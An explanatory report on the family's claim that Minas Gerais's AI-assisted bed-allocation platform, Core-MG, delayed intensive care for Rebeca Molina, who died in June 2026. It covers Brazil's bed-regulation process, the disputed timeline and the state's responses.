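# The Brazilian family's claim that an AI system denied a dying woman an intensive-care bed

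## How patients get an intensive-care bed in Brazil's public hospitals

Rebeca Cardoso Tenente Molina, aged 32, died in June 2026 after waiting about five days for an intensive-care bed in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Her family blames Core-MG, a bed-allocation platform with AI components that the state had begun using the month before. According to Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed*, they say the system scored her 6.8 when she should have been a 10. The state health department says Core-MG did not fundamentally change the criteria for managing patients or searching for beds. The state's news service, Agência Minas, says in *Minas reduz espera por leitos e agiliza internações com nova plataforma* that doctors reassess every request after the platform first classifies it.

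Both accounts take for granted a procedure that is much older than the software and that few people outside Brazil know. A doctor at the patient's bedside requests a bed, and another doctor, in an office that may be hours away by road, decides who gets it.

### Why a small-town patient depends on a transfer

An intensive-care unit keeps people alive while their organs fail. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates the profession, defines it in a resolution, CFM (2020), as a hospital area with advanced monitoring and organ support, where a specialist team works around the clock. Organ support includes ventilators for patients who cannot breathe unaided, dialysis for failed kidneys, and continuous infusions of drugs that maintain blood pressure. Most of these patients need treatment quickly. The council's earlier resolution on admissions, CFM (2016), cites studies in which a delay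 of four hours or more in reaching intensive care may have contributed to higher mortality.

Intensive-care units cost a lot to run and need trained teams, so they cluster in larger cities. When the council counted them in May 2016, only 505 of Brazil's 5,570 municipalities had one. Beds are also unevenly divided between public and private medicine. A January 2020 survey by Brazil's intensive-care association, quoted in a technical note for judges from the Minas Gerais courts (CIJMG, 2023), found 22,844 intensive-care beds in the public system and 23,004 in private hospitals. The public beds serve far more people, so there are only 1.4 for every 10,000, against 4.9 in the private network. The public average is near the bottom of the recommended range of 1 to 3, but some places have no beds at all, and the count includes beds that may be out of use for lack of equipment or staff.

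São João Nepomuceno, where Molina was in hospital before her transfer, is in one of those places. The town belongs to a health district of nine municipalities and 71,610 people. *Monitoramento PDR Micro São João Nepomuceno / Bicas* (2024), a data sheet from the state health department (SES-MG), lists no adult intensive-care beds in the district in December 2023 or April 2024. At the national public average, the district would have had about ten. These counts are from two years before Molina's illness.

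Federal policy assumes that most small hospitals will not have an intensive-care unit. Under a national regulation on emergency care, the Ministério da Saúde's *Portaria No 2048 de 5 de novembro de 2002* (2002), small municipalities take in urgent patients, assess and stabilise them, and arrange their transfer to a larger centre that serves the surrounding area. Critically ill patients in small towns are therefore expected to go to the local hospital first and then move to a bed elsewhere.

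### Who asks, who allocates and who may refuse

Patients get public intensive-care beds through the SUS (Sistema Único de Saúde), Brazil's public health system, which is free to all and which the federal, state and municipal governments run jointly. The SUS decides which waiting patient goes to which hospital bed through a process called bed regulation. In Minas Gerais, the municipalities handle planned admissions and the state normally handles urgent ones, including urgent requests for intensive care. According to CIJMG, the exceptions are Belo Horizonte, Juiz de Fora, Uberaba and Uberlândia, which took charge of the beds in their own territory. This is relevant to São João Nepomuceno because Juiz de Fora is the main city of its region.

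The bedside doctor, who is treating the patient at the hospital requesting the transfer, starts the process. Under the 2002 regulation, this doctor must exhaust what the local hospital can do before calling on the regulation centre, and must not send a patient in imminent danger of death without first treating and stabilising them. The doctor must also describe the case clearly to the centre, and remains responsible for the patient until a doctor in an advanced ambulance or at the receiving hospital takes over. Under the regulation, the judgement that a gravely ill patient needs to move is strictly medical. But where a regulation centre is operating, the bedside doctor may not send the patient anywhere without contacting it, or against its decision.

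At the centre, a regulating doctor reads the request remotely and decides whether the patient needs a transfer, what equipment and specialists the case requires, and how urgent it is compared with the others waiting. Clerical staff, known as operators, then work under the doctor's supervision to find a compatible bed, one with the equipment and specialists the patient needs. Maria Ângela Monteiro, an operator for 16 years, explained in Agência Minas' *Central que salva vidas* (April 2024) that kidney, heart and neurological patients need different hospitals. A patient with kidney failure, for example, needs one that can provide dialysis.

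Molina's twin sister, the lawyer Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, told the Brazilian news programme MG1 that "doctors lost the autonomy to decide if a patient is very seriously ill," as Gizmodo quotes her. Bedside doctors had not had the power to award intensive-care beds for many years, so she more plausibly meant that they had lost influence over how a patient's severity is ranked. Under the software that Core-MG replaced, the requesting hospital entered the patient's severity level, and the regulating doctor could then change it. If Core-MG now produces that first ranking, the bedside doctor's opinion may carry less weight at the start than it used to.

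The hospital with the bed also has a say, because the council's 2016 resolution leaves admission to the intensive-care doctor, who weighs the patient's need, the beds available and the likely benefit of treatment. The council gives first priority to patients who need life support, have a high chance of recovery and have no limits on their treatment. Patients who need close monitoring because they may soon need life support come second, ahead of patients who already need it but have a low chance of recovery.

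A hospital can refuse a patient if it gives a good reason, and the centre then tries the next hospital. However, the regulating doctor can use a mechanism called *vaga zero* ("zero vacancy") to send a patient to a hospital even if it has no free bed, and the 2002 regulation obliges the hospital to comply. Under the medical council's 2014 rule, quoted in a procedure from Rio de Janeiro's municipal health company (RioSaúde, 2023), *vaga zero* is essential for patients at risk of death but should be an exception, not a daily practice. One reason for this restraint is that the order moves a patient to a better-equipped hospital without giving that hospital another ventilator or nurse.

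The last step is transport, which a patient may have to wait for even after a bed has been found. Several bodies share responsibility for it. The requesting hospital organises the patient's departure once another hospital has accepted the patient. The regulating doctor chooses the type of ambulance, and can call for a helicopter or plane when the journey by road would take too long. Minas Gerais prosecutors concluded in a 2017 note, which CFM cites, that governments, not hospitals, must supply the vehicles. In that state, the ambulance service, the fire brigade and the state aviation command all carry patients.

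### Minas Gerais before Core-MG

From 2006 until May 2026, the state did all this through a program called SUSfácil. According to Agência Minas' *Minas aprimora regulação para agilizar transferências e busca de leitos no SUS*, published in October 2025, 13 regional centres used it to track vacancies, follow patients' conditions and search for beds. By the state's account, the earlier system was worse, with families and hospitals searching for beds piecemeal. Daniela Domingues, the official in charge of regulation, recalled in the April 2024 article that doctors or politicians used to refer patients who did not always meet clinical criteria.

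SES-MG's *Tutorial para utilização do SUSfácilMG pelas Centrais de Regulação*, the state's instructions for its own staff, describes how a request was handled. The requesting hospital filled in an electronic report and stated how severe the case was. The program used the stated severity, some diagnoses and whether the patient needed intensive care to sort the request into a group on the regulating doctor's screen. The doctor could raise or lower the severity level to match the clinical details, send questions back, deny the request, or pass it to another regional centre if the region lacked the right care. If all was in order, the centre sent a reservation request to a hospital. When every bed there was full, staff could add an "extra" bed in the program, but this did not guarantee that the hospital had room for one.

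The requesting hospital had to update the patient's condition every 12 hours. If 72 hours passed with no update, or with no reply to the centre's questions, SUSfácil cancelled the request automatically. At a centre in Belo Horizonte, where the doctors on duty handled about a thousand reports in every 24-hour shift, each return for missing details could delay a report by two to four hours or more. Long before anyone added AI, a patient's place in the queue depended partly on how well staff at the requesting hospital had filled in a form.

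In 2023 the state recorded more than 1.3 million requests for hospital admission, of which 79,143 were for intensive care, or about 217 a day. It recorded 658,823 intensive-care requests over the ten years to 2023. These figures do not show how long patients waited or how many died waiting.

But some patients did have long waits. In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Baccheretti (2021), who was the state's health secretary then and later, reported to the federal Chamber of Deputies that 248 patients were waiting for a Covid intensive-care bed. The April 2024 article, which aimed to show the system at its best, opened with a premature baby from the town of Serra do Salitre who spent almost two weeks on a ventilator waiting for a transfer to Belo Horizonte. He recovered, and his mother rated the process ten out of ten. A five-day wait in June 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence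 that the new platform had disrupted the process.

By 2025 the state was describing SUSfácil as outdated. Requests had grown, and officials wanted a tool that could exchange data with other systems and use AI to match patients to beds faster. Core-MG replaced SUSfácil on 19 May 2026, about two weeks before Molina first went into hospital.

### Why families go to court, and what a judge can do

CIJMG concedes that patients on the list commonly wait for an indefinite time, and that some get worse or die before a bed comes free. Brazil's constitution makes health a right and bars judges from refusing to hear claims of rights violations, so families ask a court to order the transfer. In Minas Gerais they usually sue the state government, because it regulates urgent admissions. The state's appeal court has tended to accept that judges may order governments to provide beds for urgent patients.

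Such a family needs a decision in hours or days, so it asks for an urgent order, which a judge can grant before hearing the whole case. Brazilian procedure requires that the claimant is probably in the right and that delay would do harm. When a patient is in organ failure, the harm is seldom in doubt. The judge will find it harder to decide whether the state has done anything wrong, or is rationing beds properly and this patient's turn has not come.

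The courts' note suggests that, where time allows, the judge should look for a medical report explaining why the patient needs intensive care and for proof that the hospital registered the request. The judge should also ask the regulation centre how full the hospitals are, where the patient stands on the list, why others are ahead, and how long the patient can safely wait. If the state says there is a queue or that there are no beds, but offers no evidence, the judge may reasonably order the admission.

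A court order is most useful when the obstacle is administrative, such as a request stalled over an unanswered question, a hospital's refusal without a good reason, or an out-of-date record of how ill the patient is. The judge's deadline makes someone look at the file, which can also reveal a mistake the family could not have seen.

When the state can show that every suitable bed is full, a court order cannot create one. Moving the patient to the top of the list pushes down people who may be sicker, whom the court has never heard from and whose families did not have a lawyer. In its note, CIJMG therefore prefers that the judge freeze public money and use it to buy a place in a private hospital. The family supplies price quotes, the judge normally takes the lowest, and the money goes straight to the hospital. CIJMG favours this over fining the state or punishing officials personally because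 it gets the patient treated without taking a public bed from someone else. It admits that the person who sued still gets ahead of others who did not.

Money helps only if a private bed is available in a hospital that can treat the illness and that the patient can reach alive. Private beds make the pool somewhat larger, but the regulating doctor faces the same limits. A favourable ruling may not bring a prompt transfer either. *Família denuncia demora na transferência de mulher entubada em BH* (Pena, 2026) reported in August that a family in Belo Horizonte was complaining of delay in moving a woman on a ventilator after a court had ruled on her case.

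## What is documented about Rebeca Molina's last days

Molina's family also went to court for a bed. She was given one about 300 kilometres away and died within hours of reaching it. Nearly everything publicly known about the days before comes from a report by MG1, a regional newscast on Brazil's Globo television network, which interviewed her twin sister and obtained a reply from the state health department. Globo's news site, G1, ran the story on 11 June 2026, and the articles that spread news of the case abroad the following week retell it.

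### From admission to death

The date of admission below comes from Gizmodo, and the date of the bed comes from RT en Español's *Muerte de mujer en espera de UCI desata críticas* (2026), which summarises G1's report. The death certificate is the only document the foreign articles cite, and none refers to a hospital record, the transfer request or a court file.

| Event | Date | Who or what it rests on |
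|---|---|---|
| Molina enters hospital with suspected gallstones | 2 June | MG1, apparently from the family |
| Her hospital requests an intensive-care bed | Not given | The state confirms that it registered her "immediately", but gives no date |
| Relatives ask a court to force the transfer | Not given, but before the transfer | The family |
| A bed opens in Oliveira | 6 June | G1, as summarised by RT en Español |
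| A private plane takes her there | 6 June, or soon after | G1, as summarised by RT en Español |
| She dies, hours after the transfer | Probably 6 June, possibly 7 June | Press accounts, with no date given |
| Cause of death: septic shock | | Death certificate, as described in the press |

The most important missing detail is the date of the request for intensive care. According to New York Telegraph's *Woman dies after AI hospital delay*, a reprint of an English-language report by the Russian state broadcaster RT, Molina's condition worsened quickly and doctors soon concluded that she needed an urgent transfer. Gizmodo writes that Molina herself reportedly asked for one. She may have, but only her bedside doctor could put her in the queue.

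The "five days" do not quite match the dates either. Her whole stay in São João Nepomuceno, from 2 to 6 June, lasted four days, or five counting both ends, and that includes any time before her doctors decided she needed intensive care. Unless she was already gravely ill on arrival, she probably spent less than five days in the queue for an intensive-care bed. RT en Español's link to G1's story refers to five days of waiting for a bed and does not mention intensive care, which suggests a possible explanation. Her doctors may have first asked for an ordinary bed in a larger hospital, then changed the request as she got worse. This is a guess, though it would fit the state's statement that it registered her immediately. If it is right, the most important time is when the request changed.

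Relatives sought an urgent court order while Molina was alive, but the foreign articles do not name the court or say whether a judge granted the order. The bed in Oliveira may have come after a judge set a deadline, or the regulation centre may have found it through its ordinary search. If a deadline produced a bed within hours, that would suggest that something other than a shortage had been delaying the transfer.

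Oliveira is a city in Minas Gerais, well beyond Juiz de Fora. Both RT reports describe the plane as private, but neither says who chartered it, who paid, or how long she waited for it once the bed was free. If the family had to find the plane themselves, the state may have failed to provide transport, which is the government's responsibility and does not depend on a severity score.

Septic shock is the most dangerous stage of an infection, in which blood pressure falls so low that organs begin to fail. A gallstone can cause it by blocking the flow of bile, which lets bacteria multiply behind the blockage. The diagnosis on the certificate fits the illness Molina was first thought to have but does not identify the source of the infection. Her family said doctors were still looking for an underlying cause when MG1 reported the case, and that botulism was one possibility.

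Botulism is a rare poisoning by a bacterial toxin that paralyses muscles, including those used for breathing. It does not normally cause septic shock by itself, so doctors may have raised the possibility because of symptoms that gallstones did not explain. None of the foreign articles gives a result. A result could affect the certificate. It could also show that the hospital had the wrong diagnosis, in which case the regulation centre may have been looking for the wrong kind of bed.

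### What her sister alleges

Molina's twin, Sâmela Cardoso Tenente Furtado, is the named source of the specific claims against Core-MG. In *Woman’s Death Blamed on Hospital’s AI System*, Wilkins quotes her at length and describes her as the family's lawyer, but does not say whether she handled the court action.

Furtado told MG1 that with a 6.8 instead of a 10, her sister would fall behind a patient at 8, or even at 6.9. She also said the system would not accept a higher severity level, even though her sister was getting worse and new test results kept coming in.

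The foreign articles do not explain how Furtado learned of the 6.8. Such an exact figure probably came from a screen, a document or someone at the hospital. The state could easily confirm or correct it. The 10 is Furtado's own view of how ill her sister was, and no doctor in these accounts endorses it. Whether 6.8 was too low depends on how the score works.

Her remark about patients at 8 and 6.9 describes how the ranking works, and she did not identify anyone who had overtaken her sister. If another patient's 8 and Molina's 6.8 were both accurate, the other patient should have gone first. The order was unfair to Molina only if someone's score was wrong or the scoring left out something that mattered.

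Furtado's most serious claim is that nobody could raise the score. In the words Wilkins quotes, the system did not allow an increase "because of the tests that were constantly feeding it data." Read literally, this means the score was calculated from the tests and a doctor who thought Molina was sicker could not enter a higher one. Gizmodo and the New York Telegraph both take her to mean instead that the score stayed low despite worsening test results.

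These would be different faults. If the results got worse and the score did not change, the new data may not have reached the calculation, or the formula may have given them too little weight. If the score followed the results correctly but did not allow for a doctor's judgement, the software may have worked as its designers intended, and the complaint is about the design. Furtado was speaking Portuguese in a television interview, so the translated word "because" is not enough to tell which she meant.

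Furtado said that the doctor at the bedside no longer decides whether a patient is gravely ill: "it's the Core." Her statement is ambiguous because Core-MG is the name of both a piece of software and the regulation centre where doctors review requests. She may have meant that the program overruled the bedside doctor, or that a regulating doctor did so, perhaps relying on the program's figure. Foreign reporters generally assumed she meant the program. A decision by a regulating doctor would be less of a break with the past, because regulating doctors could already lower a patient's severity level under SUSfácil.

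### What the state answered

The state health department denies that Core-MG harmed Molina. Its reply reached foreign readers in fragments. Pieced together from Gizmodo and the two RT reports, the department's position is that:

- it registered Molina immediately;
- Core-MG did not fundamentally change the clinical criteria or the way the state searches for beds;
- the choice of bed depends on which beds are available for the patient's clinical needs, as well as on distance;
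- doctors still oversee regulation;
- the platform makes the process faster and more transparent.

Only the statement about registration is specifically about Molina, and the translations of it differ. Gizmodo and the New York Telegraph report the department as saying that it registered her immediately, while RT en Español reports that it "regulated" her immediately. Registering a patient may mean only entering the request in the system, whereas regulating one normally involves a doctor assessing the request. It is therefore unclear whether the department was claiming that a doctor had looked at her case from the start.

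The point about clinical needs and distance helps explain why she went as far as Oliveira, but not why the transfer took until 6 June. In these versions of its reply, the department neither confirms nor disputes the 6.8. It does not say how many hospitals the centre approached. It also does not say that every compatible bed was full until 6 June, which would have been a much stronger defence. Patient confidentiality may have limited what officials could disclose.

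At a state assembly hearing on 1 July, the state qualified its earlier assurance about doctors. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (2026), an article on the Juiz de Fora news site Acessa.com, reports that the deputy health secretary, Poliana Lopes, acknowledged that staff with only secondary-level training had worked on tasks related to regulation. She said this was not the department's current model. The article does not link those staff to Molina's request.

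### How the story changed as it spread

The number of articles about Molina makes the allegations look better confirmed than they are. IBTimes UK credits MG1, but it probably took the Furtado quotations it shares with Wilkins from him, since they match his wording, including a bracketed note explaining that a CPF is a Brazilian tax ID number. Маршак's Russian report, *В Бразилии разгорелся скандал вокруг медицинского ИИ после смерти 32-летней пациентки*, credits Gizmodo, which credits MG1. None of these articles adds a witness or a document.

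Wilkins mistakenly calls Oliveira a state, which would mean that Minas Gerais had sent Molina across a state border for a bed. Gizmodo reports in its headline that she died while she waited, and IBTimes UK opens by saying that she allegedly died without receiving an intensive-care bed. Both contradict MG1, which reported that she reached intensive care and died there hours later.

IBTimes UK also reports that the family "is suing" over the death, and illustrates the story with an image it credits to ChatGPT. But it names no court, defendant or claim for damages. The only legal step it describes is the family's urgent attempt to force the transfer before Molina died. It is unclear from the article whether relatives later brought a separate suit for damages.

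Wilkins and IBTimes UK both quote Lopes saying that Core-MG provides a map of beds, updated three times a day. She was talking about the launch of the system, though a reader could easily mistake the quote for a comment on Molina's case.

The story changed most in hi-tech.ua's *AI prevented admission to intensive care*. It says Molina "begged" staff for a transfer and her relatives filed lawsuits against "law enforcement agencies". Furtado had remarked that patients with higher scores would move ahead, but the article has her saying that less vulnerable patients consistently overtook her sister. It also says the state blamed the delay purely on a shortage of the resources Molina needed. In the other accounts, the department said only that transfers depend on suitable beds being available. An admission that no suitable bed was available would be important evidence about why she waited, so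 it should not rest on what looks like a loose paraphrase.

Some Brazilian coverage from the same week is also easy to confuse with Molina's case. On 9 June, after Molina's death, the city of Juiz de Fora brought its own suit against the state over the replacement of SUSfácil (*Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*, 2026). *PJF move ação civil pública contra nova central estadual de regulação* (Zanella, 2026), a report on the same suit, highlighted the death of a mother of twins from the town of Mar de Espanha during a search for a neurological intensive-care bed. This woman appears to have been a different patient. Molina was a twin herself, and the accounts of her case mention neither children nor a search for a neurological unit.

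### Whether anyone has investigated

The hi-tech.ua headline says Brazil "investigates" the incident, but the article names no police force, prosecutor or medical council doing so. The only inquiry the foreign coverage mentions is the doctors' search for a medical cause.

Later public accounts of the platform also omit Molina's case. Agência Minas did not mention her in its 19 June review of Core-MG's first month. She does not appear in *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* either, although state prosecutors complained at the July hearing that they could not see how many patients had died while waiting for hospital beds. Without that figure, they would struggle to tell whether her death was part of a pattern.

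Brazil's medical councils handle complaints against doctors in confidence, so a case about Molina's treatment or the handling of her request could be under way despite the lack of news.

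## How Core-MG handles a request, step by step

The state health department says doctors review every case, while Molina's sister says the system decides who is gravely ill. To judge between them, we need to know what the software does between a hospital's request and the patient's departure. The state has described this mainly in two Agência Minas news articles. *Governo de Minas avança na modernização digital da regulação de leitos*, published on 2 June 2026, the day Molina went into hospital, lists the platform's functions. The second, published on 19 June, explains what happens after the software has classified a patient. Both articles promote the system and omit technical details, but complaints from doctors and prosecutors supply some of the missing information.

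| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Clinical details in mandatory fields, with test results attached | A request the centre can assess |
| Registry checks | The identities of the patient and the hospitals | A request linked to national records |
| First classification | The clinical details | Priority indicators and a provisional severity class |
| Medical review | The request and its indicators | A regulating doctor's decision on urgency and type of bed |
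| Bed search | The patient's needs and the bed map | A hospital to approach |
| Acceptance | The request and the attached tests | The hospital's agreement or refusal |
| Transport | An accepted patient | Arrival at the new hospital |

### From the form to a first classification

Staff at the requesting hospital first fill in a form with mandatory fields. Under SUSfácil, regulating doctors often had to send back incomplete reports, which could delay a request by hours each time. Mandatory fields should prevent some of these returns, because staff see what is missing before they send the request.

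A problem arises when the hospital cannot supply the missing information. The SUSfácil manual, SES-MG (2023), defined a requesting establishment as one that provides urgent care and works 24 hours a day, which includes places with very little equipment. Suppose a field asks for a blood test that the local laboratory does not run at night. Staff can wait until morning, or they can enter yesterday's result to get the request through. Software can easily check that a field contains a number, but it cannot detect that the patient has got much worse since the test. Poliana Cardoso Lopes, the deputy health secretary, told Agência Minas at the launch that hospital teams had to complete the fields well for the state to transfer patients according to need. The state has not said which fields are mandatory or what happens when a result is unavailable.

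Hospitals can also attach test results. Isabella Brasil Teixeira manages the internal regulation unit, the team that handles bed requests, at Hospital e Maternidade Therezinha de Jesus in Juiz de Fora. She told Agência Minas that the attachments help her hospital's doctor evaluate a patient before accepting a transfer. Neither she nor the state says that the software also reads them.

If Core-MG calculates a patient's priority only from the typed fields, a worse blood result attached as a file won't change the score until someone also updates the form. This could explain one of the family's complaints, because relatives would see new tests being submitted while the score stayed the same. Checking when staff in São João Nepomuceno last changed each field would show whether this happened.

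How often hospitals must update a request is also unknown. SUSfácil required an update every 12 hours. If Core-MG kept that interval, a patient with a severe infection could go into shock while the centre was still relying on a blood pressure reading from that morning.

The platform exchanges data with CadSUS, the national registry of people who use the public health system, and CNES, the national registry of health establishments and their services. Linking a request to CadSUS should prevent duplicate records and spare staff from typing the same details twice, but it may make it harder to register patients who arrive without documents. At the state assembly hearing on 1 July, the prosecutor Josely Ramos Pontes said she had received reports of this problem, according to *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas*. Lopes replied that the system does allow these patients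 to be registered and promised to look into the reports. Molina is unlikely to have had this problem, since the state says it registered her immediately.

The software uses the completed fields to generate what the state calls indicators of clinical priority, then uses those indicators to make a first classification by severity. It does this using care protocols, which are written rules for assessing patients with particular conditions. The state's two articles do not mention a scale from 0 to 10, or any number. The only public evidence that Core-MG gives patients a score like 6.8 comes from Molina's family. The state refers to indicators in the plural, so the 6.8 may have been one of several figures on the regulating doctor's screen.

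The classification could be wrong even if staff filled in every field correctly. If the protocol depends on the diagnosis, a patient entered as a gallstone case may stay under the gallstone rules after an infection has become the greater danger. Any scoring method that starts from a diagnosis would have been hard to apply to Molina, because her doctors were unsure what was wrong with her.

### The regulating doctor's review

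Agência Minas reports that regulating doctors reassess each request after the software first classifies it. They consider clinical criteria, severity, the type of care the patient needs and which compatible beds are available. This reassessment is the state's best answer to the charge that a machine decided Molina's place in the queue. If the report is accurate, at least one doctor looked at her request before anyone offered her a bed.

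The protection the review gives depends on how thorough it is. By the state's count, requests rose from about 2,500 a day under SUSfácil to about 4,500 a day in Core-MG's first month, or roughly three a minute. If a doctor spent only five minutes on each, the reviews would take 375 hours of work a day, which would require about 16 doctors working at all times. A doctor with less time than that would have good reason to rely on the software's ranking and open the attached tests only when something looked odd.

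The state has not said how many regulating doctors it has on duty, but it did plan to hire more. Agência Minas' *Inscrições de processo seletivo para médicos reguladores em Minas terminam nesta terça-feira* reported in January 2026 on an internal selection, open to doctors already in public service, for three immediate posts of 24 hours a week and a reserve list for later vacancies. The new doctors were to join those already working in regulation, so the three posts give little indication of the size of the whole team.

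Patients may also need more than one review, because a doctor who correctly judges a request when it arrives can still miss what happens the next day. Molina's condition worsened quickly, so she needed another review. Under Core-MG, that review may depend on whether new data move the request back up the doctor's screen. If so, a score that stays too low keeps the patient too far down the list and gives the doctor no reason to reopen the file.

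### A bed map that may be eight hours old

Once the doctor has decided what a patient needs, the centre looks for a bed. Lopes presented the new bed map, updated three times a day, as a major improvement in control. Hospitals' internal regulation units supply much of its information.

If the updates are evenly spaced, the map can be up to eight hours old and is four hours old on average. The Federal Council of Medicine links a four-hour delay in reaching intensive care to a possible rise in mortality. An intensive-care bed that comes free just after an update may stay off the map for nearly eight hours, while one that fills at that point still looks free, and the centre loses time asking for it.

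The true delay may be shorter, because Agência Minas also describes continuous monitoring of hospital capacity, with automated cross-checking of data to find vacancies and contingency beds. Hospitals may update the whole map three times a day, while admissions and transfers update individual beds in between. The state has not explained how the continuous monitoring relates to the three daily updates. In October 2025 it promised real-time data integration, and three updates a day would fall well short of that.

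The map also has to show what each hospital can treat. CNES lists services and equipment, but an entry for neurosurgery does not guarantee that a neurosurgeon is on duty on a given night. Pontes told the July hearing that Core-MG contained inconsistent information about which procedures hospitals were qualified to perform. Airton Carlos da Silva, a doctor who used to coordinate SUSfácil in greater Belo Horizonte and now regulates admissions for the city, said patients had already been sent to hospitals without the right facilities.

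Wrong data of this kind can also hide a suitable hospital. If the map omits a hospital that could have taken the patient, nobody there hears of the request, and the wait looks like an ordinary shortage. This error is harder to notice than sending a patient to a hospital that cannot treat her. If bad data delayed Molina's transfer, an omitted hospital is the more likely cause, since she did eventually reach a unit that admitted her.

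Silva also reported difficulty connecting the state's system with the municipal ones. Juiz de Fora manages its own beds, so a poor connection could have given the state's staff late or incomplete information about beds there, the most obvious place to send Molina. There is no direct evidence that this happened. The list of hospitals the centre approached, with the times, would show whether it did.

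On the day of the hearing, *Audiência debate impactos do novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas* (2026) listed vacancies disappearing from the system among the reported problems. A vacancy may disappear because of a software fault, because another patient took the bed, or because the hospital closed the bed for lack of staff. These would all look the same to the requesting hospital.

According to Agência Minas, Core-MG is supposed to follow referral grids, which set out where patients from each territory should go for each type of care, and to keep patients close to their home region whenever there is a compatible bed. But in June, municipal officials around Passos, in the south-west of the state, told Folha da Manhã, a local newspaper, that Core-MG was sending patients to distant cities even when suitable care was available nearby. The nearby hospitals may have offered the right specialty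 but been full.

But the complaint fits a larger change, in which Core-MG moved control of the search from the old regional centres to Belo Horizonte and gave regional offices a supporting role. The state wanted uniform procedures in place of regional habits. A central team can see beds across the state, which may be how it found one for Molina in Oliveira. But it may know less about which local hospital will take a difficult patient if someone calls. Folha da Manhã found that by late August the municipalities reported better communication with the centre, though seriously ill patients still had long waits.

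### Acceptance and transport

A doctor at the hospital with the bed then reads the request and the attached tests before accepting or refusing the patient. If a test result is old, the doctor may misjudge her condition even if the software has ranked her correctly. The hospital may refuse her because she looks too well to need intensive care, or accept her and then find that she needs equipment it does not have.

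Core-MG records how long a request waits for regulation, how long the receiving hospital takes to consider it, and when the centre chooses a destination. These times would show how much of the disputed five days Molina's request spent at each stage. A long wait for regulation would suggest that the ranking or the doctor's review caused the delay, though a shortage of beds could have the same effect. If the request spent a long time with the hospitals, that would suggest they caused the delay.

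The state has explained transport less than any other step. Its descriptions of Core-MG stop when the patient has a destination, so it is unclear whether the platform books ambulances and aircraft or staff arrange them by other means. In *Governo de Minas destaca avanços e recorde de investimentos na saúde pública*, Agência Minas reported that the state had spent R$269 million on aircraft and another R$354 million on expanding the ambulance and air medical services. If Molina's family nevertheless had to find her plane themselves, the time they spent looking would not appear in any of the three intervals that Core-MG records.

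### Where the system came from

The state was looking for AI to rank patients well before it had a new platform. In 2024 the health department (SES-MG) published a call for ideas, *Conheças os desafios de inovação do SUS-MG*, that set out eight problems for innovators to solve. One was how to automate regulation of planned and urgent care by applying AI, machine-learning algorithms and prioritisation protocols to SUSfácil, the old program, which the department was then thinking of improving. Because the call asked for proposals, it is good evidence of what officials wanted but not of what they later bought.

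By October 2025 the plan had changed to replacing SUSfácil. The department had partnered with LAIS, a health technology laboratory at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Norte, to develop a platform called Regulação 4.0. Fábio Baccheretti, the state health secretary, told Agência Minas that officials had studied other states' systems until they found the right one. The project was still at the stage of gathering technical requirements, and Core-MG went live seven months later.

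The LAIS/UFRN laboratory was still recruiting postgraduate students and researchers for the Minas Gerais project through *Edital Nº 016/2024*, a notice signed on 9 October 2025 despite the year in its number. Some would write software, and others would study how the state regulated access to care. The selection was due to end on 31 October, less than seven months before the launch.

On 28 April 2026, LAIS/UFRN published a second notice, *Edital Nº 004/2026* (2026), seeking people who could run databases, servers and cloud systems, preferably ones where a failure would have serious consequences. Applications closed on 3 May and the final results were due on 11 May, eight days before Core-MG replaced SUSfácil across the state. The notice suggests that the laboratory expected a system to carry a heavy load soon.

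The State Health Council, a public oversight body, told the July hearing that it had recommended launching Core-MG first in regions with less demand, and that the department had not followed its advice. Silva said that regulating doctors had no part in developing the tool and received too little training. According to *Sistema SUSFácil gera embate entre Prefeitura de Juiz de Fora e Estado*, the city of Juiz de Fora complained that poor data migration from SUSfácil made queues harder to manage. Molina entered hospital two weeks after the switch, so her request almost certainly began in Core-MG, but migration errors could still have affected her if they distorted the records of patients ahead of her.

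### Whether Core-MG is the LAIS platform

The state does not name the developer in its main articles about the launch, and the names it uses for the system make the developer harder to identify. In January it described hiring regulating doctors as preparation for "the Core" and for the Regulação 4.0 platform, as if they were separate. In June it also used "Core" for the software. Officials and reporters have expanded the abbreviation in at least three ways.

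In January, the name "Core" must have meant the regulation centre, since the doctors were going to work there and it would have its headquarters in Belo Horizonte. Regulação 4.0 was the program they would use there. When both opened in May, the state seems to have used one name for both.

Other evidence supports this. Core-MG does the job that the state had given to Regulação 4.0, and just before the launch LAIS was hiring people to keep systems running. There is no sign of another developer. But the laboratory's notices do not name Core-MG, and its April recruitment could have been for a later system.

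Probably only part of the platform went live in May. *Requisitos técnicos para cotação e contratação*, apparently from July 2025, describes work for a company that would help build the Minas Gerais system. It was issued by FUNPEC, a research foundation that supports the university's project. The plan was for 24 months of development, followed by at least 12 months of support. The work covered appointments, tests, dialysis, cancer treatment and surgery as well as emergencies, and allowed for up to 854 regulation centres. Minas Gerais has 853 municipalities, so the figure looks like one centre for each plus one for the state.

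On that timetable, development would run until at least mid-2027. The state launched Core-MG less than a year into it, and its June articles describe only hospital admissions and transfers. The most likely explanation is that Core-MG runs on an early version of Regulação 4.0, with the module for urgent beds introduced first. LAIS may have saved time by adapting software from its home state. Barreto (2024) studied an existing system there, RegulaRN, in a doctoral thesis from the university, *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao ecossistema de regulação*. Reusing parts of RegulaRN would help explain how the project could go from requirements to a statewide launch in seven months.

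The state could instead have bought a temporary system elsewhere while LAIS finished its own. A health workers' union put the investment in Core-MG at R$23 million and asked the state audit court to examine it. If the court does, the payments should show who supplied the software.

### What officials mean by AI

"AI" could refer to either of two ways of producing Molina's score. In a rule-based score, people set the points and thresholds in advance, such as how many points to add for low blood pressure or for needing a ventilator. A machine-learning model gets its scoring rule from records of past patients, by finding which combinations of details tended to come before death or some other outcome. Either method can produce a figure like 6.8. The AI might also play no part in the score and only help match patients with beds.

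In October 2025, Baccheretti described bed matching, telling Agência Minas that AI would speed up the filtering and cross-checking of data. He made a broader claim in March 2026, in Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*, saying that the technology would help professionals sort cases and identify severe ones faster. He added that it "does not replace the doctor". The broader claim is much closer to what Molina's family alleges, because a program that identifies severe cases can also miss one.

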